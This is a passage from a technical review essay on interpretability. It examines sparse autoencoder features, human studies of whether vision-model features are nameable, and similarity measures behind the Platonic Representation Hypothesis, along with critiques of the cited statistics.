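This limits what the usual causal test can establish. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ran a careful version of it on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first used the model's weights to select entries whose directions favour a coherent group of output words, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, about a quarter of entries qualified, averaged over layers. They then set a selected entry's activation to zero on a passage where it was strongly active, and measured the change in the model's score for the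 word it favoured most. As a control, they did the same with a non-qualifying entry that was active at the same position and matched in size. The selected entry had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Median changes were between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

That is good evidence that the network uses the selected entries causally, though the selection favours this result, because they chose directions that point towards certain words and then measured the scores of those words. It doesn't show whether each direction is a unit of the network's computation or a bundle of several, since removing a bundle can also have a large and specific effect, as removing "red triangle" from network A does.

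Changing the network's own weights would give better evidence. If a direction is a unit, altering the weights that read it should change one behaviour in every context where the feature matters, and little else. In a fractured network, the same change would affect some contexts and miss others. Different autoencoders should also find the same feature. The stable entries in GPT-2 reappear with new seeds, but Leask and colleagues' results suggest that many entries would split or merge in a dictionary of another size. To make a convincing case that a network is crisp, researchers would therefore start with a direction that autoencoders of several types and sizes find in the trained network but not in a randomised copy. Before altering any weights, they would predict which behaviours will change and which will stay the same.

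## Human-likeness: whether features match concepts people have

Even if a direction passes all of those tests, a person who looks at the inputs that activate it may not be able to tell what it represents.

### Four senses of human-likeness

So far human-likeness has had two senses, one for features and one for similarities. Experiments with human participants need two more:

- *Naming*: people can say what activates a feature, or at least recognise it in a new input.
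- *Similarity*: inputs that people judge alike also get similar activations.
- *Evidence*: the network's output depends on the same parts of the input that people use.
- *Learnability*: people could acquire the concept if someone taught it to them.

Network D satisfies two of the four criteria. It fails naming because its only unit stores a product that has no everyday name. It fails similarity because it gives identical activations to the red triangle and the blue square, which share neither colour nor shape. It satisfies the other two because its output depends on colour and shape, which people would also use to tell the objects apart, and because people can learn its rule in a few seconds.

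Naming can hold without similarity. A network with activations $(2a, b)$ has one unit for colour and one for shape, but its colour unit is twice as strong. The red triangle is therefore 2 away from the red square and 4 away from the blue triangle, which makes the blue triangle the odd one out of the three. Someone who cares more about shape would pick the red square. Similarity can also hold without naming, at least for single units. Network C keeps every distance in network A, but its units respond to combinations.

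Evidence can suggest that a unit matches a concept when it does not. Suppose that in a set of photographs, every triangle lies on a wooden table. A unit that responds to wood would look like a triangle unit to anyone who saw only those photographs. A concept with a short rule is also not always easy to learn. With twenty yes-or-no attributes instead of two, the rule behind D still fits in a sentence (count the attributes with value $-1$ and check whether the number is even), but nobody could apply it at a glance.

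### Choosing between two images

An obvious way to test whether people can name a unit is to show them what activates it and see whether they can predict how it responds to something new. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran this test on 767 units from nine image models. The models ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, the oldest) to 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

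For each unit, crowd workers saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. With photographs as the examples, workers chose correctly around 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. There was some reason to expect larger models to do better, because a network with more units has less need for superposition, so each unit could respond to fewer unrelated things. Synthetic images optimised to activate the unit helped workers less than photographs did. Units were also no easier to interpret in models whose decisions were closer to human ones.

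The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Participants understood fairly well what activates a unit most, but understood little about how it responds to other images.

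Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. People can get the answer by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. If the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the new images, the other image is probably the right choice, whatever it shows. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model, ResNet-50, and 53.6% on another, ViT-B/32.

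In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. This conclusion depends on subtraction being the right correction. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain over its baseline gives 23 out of 40 and 26.4 out of 46.4, or roughly 57% for both. With either correction, the original three-point difference means little. The finding that scale brings no improvement is also weaker, since baselines can differ between models by more than the scores do.

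### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and compute activations for each patch. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

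The features were entries of sparse autoencoders fitted to each model's last layer. Each autoencoder had 7,680 entries (3,840 for ViT-S), with 38 active at a time. To get comparable features, the study used the same 559 photographs for every model, one from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes. For each photograph, it kept the three features that mattered most to a classifier trained on the model's activations. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 distinct features depending on the model.

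For each feature, participants saw one synthetic image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps of where in each photograph it is active. In the pointing task, which measures what the paper calls *localizability*, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on $p$, the share of pixels whose heat-map value is no higher than the value at the click, and on $p_\mu$, the same share for the map's mean value:

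$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5, the score for clicking on a pixel of average heat, as chance. But if a person clicks at random, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$. If the feature is active in a small region, most pixels are below the mean and $p_\mu$ might be 0.8, so random clicks would average 0.35. The scoring therefore somewhat penalizes features with small active regions. A person could also score well by clicking on the main object in every photograph, and a version of the task without the explanations would show how much this contributes to the scores.

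In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. *Plausibility* is the average CLIP similarity between the description and image crops around the places where the feature is most active. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

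The table gives median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100. The last two columns come from a companion abstract, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre). Coarse similarity is the percentage of trials on which the model, shown three objects, picks the same odd one out as people do. Chance is 33%.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | Coarse similarity (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
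|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 47.5 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 50.6 | 78.9 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 41.9 | 84 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 43.3 | 83.9 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.7 | 78.2 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 40.8 | 80 |

Participants found ViT-B's features easier to locate than those of any foundation model, and their descriptions of ViT-B's features were more plausible and more consistent. The models rank similarly on the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.84 between localizability and plausibility.

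The size of the gap is less certain. ViT-S, which is supervised, has nearly the same localizability as DINOv3 and CLIP, so supervision alone does not put a model ahead. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Supervised models may also have an advantage in this experiment because their training already rewards features that separate categories people chose, and the experiment picked features by how much they help with such categories.

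### What goes with recognisable features

Colin and colleagues then checked which properties of a model go with its scores. One was *locality*, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heat map $x$ with $n$ pixels it is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 if every pixel is equally active and 1 if only one pixel is active. Asterisks in the next table mark correlations with a p-value below 0.05.

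| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing images into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches that belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Use of the image regions that people use | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine similarity judgements (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
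| Fine similarity judgements (Levels dataset) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Coarse similarity judgements (Levels dataset) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coarse similarity judgements (THINGS dataset) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Locality | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |

The row on image regions tests the evidence sense and shows almost no relation to naming. A model can rely on the same part of a picture as people do and still encode it in a way they don't recognise. Models that better match people's similarity judgements do have more recognisable features when the judgements are coarse, meaning that they compare things from different categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass. This doesn't hold for fine judgements, which compare things within a category, such as two species of butterfly.

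The top three rows suggest that better performance did not bring more recognisable features in these six models. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and task performance are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that. With this sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant, so even −0.77 is not significant, although it would be a strong negative relation if it were real.

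The positive result for coarse similarity is fragile for the same reason. The paper describes its coefficients as rank correlations, but 0.84 is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of its scores. The rank correlation between localizability and coarse similarity is 0.77, with a p-value of about 0.10. CLIP and ViT-B differ by only a tenth of a point on coarse similarity, and swapping their ranks would raise the correlation to 0.89.

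The result for locality is stronger because it holds for all three measures and can't come from the pointing score, which penalises concentrated features more. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, also has a localizability nearly 9 points higher than DINOv2's. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between concentrated activity and interpretability across individual units. If concentration itself made features easier to recognise, we would expect that relation to appear in their data too. The two studies used different tasks, and one tested single units while the other tested autoencoder entries, so the conflict is unresolved.

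These results cover only images and the last layer of each model. The choice of layer could matter for CLIP and SigLIP in particular, because vision transformers trained on images and text match people best in their middle layers, according to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*. The features also depend on the autoencoder, as they do in language models. A second autoencoder with a different seed reproduced 50% to 84% of the entries, where a match means a cosine above 0.5. Keeping only the reproducible entries changed the localizability scores by at most 3.3 points.

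DINOv2 had the highest share of reproducible entries (84%) but the lowest localizability. CLIP had the lowest share (50%), and its localizability was almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's. By this measure, a dictionary can be stable even when people struggle to recognise what it contains.

### Why confidence misled

DINOv2's features came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility, but participants were more confident in their descriptions of them than in their descriptions of any other model's features. The differences in confidence are small (3.68 for DINOv2 and 3.61 for ViT-B on a five-point scale), so the surprise is mainly that confidence wasn't lower for DINOv2. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

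Colin and colleagues did not test what caused this. One likely explanation is that confidence reflects how easily a person finds something the nine photographs have in common. If they all show dogs, "dogs" comes to mind at once, even if the feature responds to the grass behind them or to one part of the muzzle. Participants do not find out during the describing task when their description is wrong. DINOv2's low agreement score fits this explanation, because different people felt sure of different descriptions of the same feature. Researchers who browse a model's features and find that most "make sense" are in much the same position as the participants.

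### Training a network to match human similarity judgements

If coarse similarity does make features recognisable, training a model to match human judgements should help. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Human judgements are expensive to collect, so they first adjusted one large image model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices on 1,854 objects. They then used this model to judge a much larger set of ImageNet photographs in groups of three, and trained other models to reproduce its judgements.

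The Levels dataset, collected to test the outcome, contains judgements from 473 people. On coarse judgements, the models agreed with the majority of participants 36% to 57% of the time before the extra training and 66% to 69% afterwards. A single participant agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the trained models matched the typical answer more often than one person usually does. Before the extra training, the ViT-B classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, but afterwards it represented them as close to other animals. The trained models also did better at most tasks that required learning a category from a single example.

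Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test whether single features became easier to name, and their training objective does not guarantee it. The objective compares models through the matrix $S = XX^{T}$, whose entries are the similarities between pairs of images. As with CKA, rotating the activations leaves $S$ unchanged. Networks A, B and C therefore match human similarities to the same degree, so this comparison does not favour the one whose units have names. A second term in the objective keeps the weights close to their original values, but the original units may not have been nameable either.

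The argument is weaker for autoencoder entries. The dictionary can rotate with the activations, so its entries depend on how the images are arranged relative to one another. The extra training changes that arrangement. Once all the animal images are close together, an autoencoder is more likely to include an entry for animals. This would explain the correlation with coarse similarity, if the correlation is real.

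The two studies rank the models' human-likeness differently. Before the extra training, ViT-B had the worst score on coarse judgements (36%) and DINOv2 the best (57%) among the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested. In the companion abstract, ViT-B scores 50.6% on THINGS and DINOv2 only 41.9%. The choice of dataset probably isn't the whole reason, because Colin and colleagues report a positive correlation with localizability on Levels too, which would be hard to get if DINOv2 were best and ViT-B worst. Different versions of the models or different ways of reading their activations could explain the difference. The cleanest test would be to run the pointing task on one model before and after the extra training, so that little else changes.

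### Teaching people a concept they lack

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make no sense to people. Such features would fail the naming test, but people might still be able to learn them. Chess is a good place to test this, because people's answers can be checked against a strong program's moves.

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, yet many of its internal features match human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can detect many of chess players' concepts in the network's activations, and that these concepts become detectable around the time its knowledge of openings develops fastest. Probes alone don't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts the way a player would.

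In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts that human players do not already have. They kept only those that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. Their results improved, although the teaching did not work for every concept.

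The study is good evidence that people can learn concepts they have no name for. Nobody had a word for these concepts beforehand, and the test only required the grandmasters to choose the right move. The study is much weaker evidence about how many of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn. The selection step removed any concept that the other AI failed to learn, which may well have excluded the ones people would find hardest. The students were also among the best players in the world, and four students are too few to separate the effect of teaching from that of practice with much precision.

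### Descriptions written by language models

Asking people about every feature is impractical. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and a modern dictionary can have many times as many entries. Researchers therefore often use other models instead, as they did to describe autoencoder entries in GPT-2 and Pythia. In an early example cited by Colin and colleagues, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain single neurons and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. For image networks, CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match each neuron to the closest phrase in a large vocabulary.

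A high prediction score means that a short text captures some regularity in the feature's activity. It doesn't show that the feature matches a concept people have. Network D's unit would get a perfect score for "red triangles and blue squares", which is accurate but not a concept anyone had. A language model may also apply a description that people can't, such as the rule with twenty attributes. And because randomly initialised networks can score about as well as trained ones, a good description need not reflect anything the network learned.

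The choice of test inputs matters just as much. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 1,000 photographs, all of dogs. The ten that activate it most strongly show golden retrievers, and the other 90 show other breeds. A description based on those ten might be "golden retrievers". This description scores perfectly if the test compares the ten with photographs that don't activate the unit, but it misses 90 of the 100 if the test covers every photograph that does. Accuracy dropped when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, which suggests that human interpretations often have this weakness. Automatic interpretations that start from the same kind of examples are likely to share it.

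Scores from matching text to images, including the plausibility measure in the pointing-and-describing study, have a further problem. CLIP compares the description with the photographs, not with the feature. In one example, it scored "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" equally on the whole photograph, and gave the more specific description a higher score only on a crop around the most active region. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models, and SigLIP's features still came last every time. This consistency makes comparisons between networks more credible, but it doesn't show that a particular description is right. Testing that would require using the description to predict where the feature is active in new images, then checking the prediction against the network's activations.

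## Agreement between models: what similarity measures show

Researchers who have a tested description of a feature in one network want to reuse it in another. That works only if the other network has the same feature, and "the same" can mean several things.

### A ladder of agreement

There are at least five standards for comparing two networks on the same inputs:

| What the networks share | How to test it | What the test ignores |
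|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Compare each input's list of nearest neighbours | How far away the neighbours are |
| Distances | Compare the tables of distances or similarities, as CKA does | Which units or directions carry which property |
| Subspaces | Check whether a linear map turns each representation into the other | How strongly each network represents each property |
| Individual features | Match units or dictionary entries one by one | Whether later layers use them |
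| Causal use | Change the matched feature in both networks and compare the outputs | The rest of the computation, and any inputs outside the test |

Two networks can agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours but differ on how far apart the inputs are. Suppose one network places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the last two inputs are 4 apart in the first and 90 apart in the second.

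The ladder is not strictly ordered, because representations that agree exactly on distances also agree on subspaces. If all distances match, one representation is a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other. But agreement on subspaces does not guarantee matching distances. For example, shrinking the shape unit of network A from the four-shapes example to a tenth changes its activations from $(a, b)$ to $(a, 0.1b)$. A linear map still turns each version into the other, but the distance between the red triangle and the red square falls from 2 to 0.2, and CKA between the two versions is only 0.71.

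Training on more data doesn't always make two networks agree on the distances between their representations of inputs, even when they learn the same task equally well. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it without any nonlinear function. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs reached a CKA of 0.99, however many training examples they saw, because the random starting weights kept influencing the distances. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. At those sizes, the subspaces agreed reliably with either method.

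Distances can match when individual units don't, as in networks A and B. Two networks can also use matched features differently. For example, both might have a unit for colour, but if one sorts objects by colour and the other by shape, changing that unit affects only the first network's answers.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Most of the debate about agreement concerns neighbours and distances, and it started with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, so a network that models either kind of data well enough should represent that scene.

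Some of their evidence came from earlier work on *model stitching* by Lenc and Vedaldi, who connected the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a learned linear map plus a constant. The combined networks still performed well, even when the two halves came from networks trained on different datasets. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

Huh and colleagues added two measurements of their own. They grouped 78 vision models by how many tasks each could solve on a standard benchmark, then computed the average overlap between the models' nearest neighbours within each group. Groups that solved more tasks had more overlap. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, so that each model produced a list of neighbours for the same items. Better language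 models overlapped more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2 also scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics.

These results support the claim that models' representations are becoming more similar, but they are much weaker evidence that the representations are converging on a model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls the further claim about reality unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint using a probability distribution over events in the world, but a distribution isn't itself a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge to it.

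*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related objection that measures based on what varies together cannot determine what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. For example, on photographs where every triangle lies on a wooden table, a network that represents triangles and one that represents wood would agree perfectly.

The growth in agreement also depended on the measure. Huh and colleagues themselves reported only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA instead of comparing neighbours, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

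### How unrelated networks come to look similar

Stronger models usually have more units per layer and more layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that both can raise similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

To see the effect of width, take two unrelated representations, each with $d$ independent units of equal variance, and measure them on $n$ inputs. The true covariance between a unit of one and a unit of the other is zero, but the covariance measured on $n$ inputs misses zero by a random amount, whose square averages $1/(n-1)$. The numerator of CKA adds up these squares over all $d^2$ pairs of units. Squares can't cancel, so the total averages

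$$\frac{d^2}{n-1}.$$

When there are many more inputs than units, the denominator is about $d$, so the chance score is about $d/n$. In wider networks the denominator is larger, which keeps the score below 1, and the chance score is close to $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, the number Gröger and colleagues used, two unrelated networks with 1,024 such units each would score about 0.5. Real activations vary mainly in fewer directions, so their chance score is lower but still above zero.

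The nearest-neighbour overlap expected by chance does not depend on network width. Each input has $n-1$ possible neighbours, and the measure compares the $k$ nearest in each network. If the networks are unrelated, each of the $k$ neighbours in one has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among the $k$ in the other, so the expected fraction shared is also $k/(n-1)$. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%.

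Deeper networks are more likely to get a high similarity score by chance. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 2 layers each give 4 comparisons, and two with 128 layers each give 16,384. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 16,384 about four. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

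### Correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by breaking the link between the two networks' inputs. They shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take roughly the 95th percentile of the scores as a threshold $\tau$. If $s$ is the score with the correct pairing, and 1 is the highest possible score, the calibrated score is

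$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect agreement remains 1.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely two representations fit after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are.

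Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. Their correction is needed for comparing networks of different sizes. It leaves much weaker evidence for global convergence, but does not eliminate it, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive.

### When calibration changes the trend

Subtracting a chance level can change a trend if the chance level itself grows with the models. For neighbours it is always $k/(n-1)$. For CKA, Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all shuffles:

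$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}.$$

The *participation ratio* (PR) is the effective number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. A layer with an unusually high ratio can set the threshold for the whole comparison, even if the best real match is between other layers.

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The raw score rises by half, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Shi and colleagues found this kind of change in three of the four language-model families they tested. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

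| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families when they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end. Calibrating a version of CKA whose chance level is zero by construction also left its trends almost unchanged. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

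That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the table makes it look. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results rest on three model sizes each, and three models fall into any particular order one time in six by chance. Shi and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would persist if each pair of layers was calibrated before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88. Taking the maximum can't be the only cause, since a chance level that rises with model size can distort the comparison whichever step comes first.

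How researchers prepare the activations also affects the scores, even for neighbour-based measures. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each activation vector to unit length. With clipping, the middle layers of BLOOMZ show positive trends for both CKA (0.70) and neighbour overlap (0.84) after the average shuffled score is subtracted. Without it, the trends are −1.00 and −0.92.

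### Structure, geometry and scale

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to comparing neighbour overlap with CKA, which is that the measures differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If one measure keeps its trend and the other loses it, either difference could be responsible.

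To separate them, You et al. needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links shared by two networks' trees. After calibration, this overlap generally grew with model capability, as neighbour overlap does.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to match, giving each link a weight of

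$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two networks' distances after scaling, and $\tau$ now sets how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau = 0.01$. At these three settings, neighbour agreement kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree agreement kept 83%, 35% and 6%. Stricter matching is bound to lower the scores. The more informative result is that the growth with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees.

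This is good evidence that networks agree on relationships more than on distances, but weaker evidence that they share global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, as Shi and colleagues point out. In their test, these links made up about 88% of those that two networks shared. That explains why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. The remaining links, which join clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly every pair of networks, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

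Two networks might still order all distances the same way and differ only in how they stretch them. Shi and colleagues tested this by looking for an increasing function that converts one network's squared distances into the other's. For the typical pair of models, the best such function explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than rescaling and shifting the distances did. The networks must therefore differ mostly in which distances are larger.

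Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested it on much larger sets and found that it collapses unless the number of neighbours grows too. Shi and colleagues reproduced the effect with ten neighbours. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85% as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. This is partly because each input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in the larger set, so overlap requires finer agreement. Relative to chance, however, agreement rose from about 2 times the expected overlap to about 14 times.

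The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that neighbour overlap grows with capability, although this trend reverses without clipping, which needs an explanation. Whether global similarity grows is unsettled, because the result depends on the layers chosen and the correction. None of these studies finds that distances match closely across vision and language models. Neighbour overlap is also low, with more than nine out of ten neighbours differing even in the smallest of those image sets.

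### Agreement on 800 problems

Average scores can hide differences between inputs and between layers. To look for such differences, Usama and Chang ran 16 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

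For each model, they took the point of decision to be the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA was 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 in those after it, and the drop was larger than 0.4 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently.

The drop is large and consistent, but how to interpret it depends on where the decision happens. A probe might predict success from a problem's topic or length well before the model reaches an answer. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures cover very different layers.

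Agreement between models was higher on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. If agreement came from modelling reality well, we would expect it to be higher on the problems that more models solved. Chance probably inflates both CKA scores, because each group has only about 200 problems and the models have more than a thousand units per layer. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the groups are similar in size. Neighbour overlap, which would be only about 2% by chance here, was also higher on the problems that fewer models solved (0.645 against 0.584).

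The pattern does not hold in every subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems, at 0.76 compared with 0.89 on easy ones. The unweighted average of the four differences is about 0.02, much smaller than the 0.067 for all the problems together. The mix of benchmarks may therefore account for part of the overall result, because any model can tell a mathematics problem from a science question, and a set of problems from a more varied mix of benchmarks will tend to have a higher CKA.

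Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because it allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, formal logic should behave like mathematics, which someone could test.

### A shared signal that changes few answers

The probe results described earlier are also weaker than they first appear. The transferred probes beat the 62.9% baseline in 78 of the 91 pairs, so the models probably share some signal, but the average gain over the baseline is only about three percentage points.

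Removing the signal changed 1.5% of answers in the first test, which used only the 5 problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5% in the larger test, which used 224 problems. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. The larger test supports this for the signal they removed, but provides little evidence about other shared features. A direction that predicts success may only track how hard a problem looks. Removing it would leave the features that produce the answer intact, so few answers should change even if models shared those features too.

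Usama and Chang's most surprising result was that networks with random weights agreed with one another more than trained networks did (a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612). Width alone can't explain this, because neighbour overlap was also higher for the random networks (0.592 against 0.435), and its chance level with 800 problems is below 1%. In their explanation, transformers start out similar because they share an architecture, and training then drives them apart as each develops specialised computations.

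The initial similarity probably arises because random layers preserve some of the structure in the text, which is also why random networks get good descriptions. Training then makes each network emphasise some differences and ignore others, and which ones it emphasises can vary between networks.

Shuffling the inputs doesn't control for this kind of similarity. It estimates how much agreement to expect between unrelated networks, but two random networks given the same problems are related through their inputs. To measure what training adds, researchers also need the random-network control that Heap and colleagues recommend for sparse autoencoders. The similarity between random networks shows that a CKA of 0.8 or 0.9 is not by itself evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. It doesn't refute convergence, which is a claim about how agreement changes among trained networks as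 they become more capable.

### Dictionaries for several models

None of these scores measures whether individual features match. Bangachev and colleagues came closer by fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each model they studied. They then compared the similarities between inputs across models, using both the original activations and the sparse features. Agreement between vision and language models was often higher for the sparse features. They suggest that models share information about which attributes an object has but weight those attributes differently, which would explain why models agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on the distances between them. But because the comparison uses similarities between inputs, it doesn't pair individual features across models.

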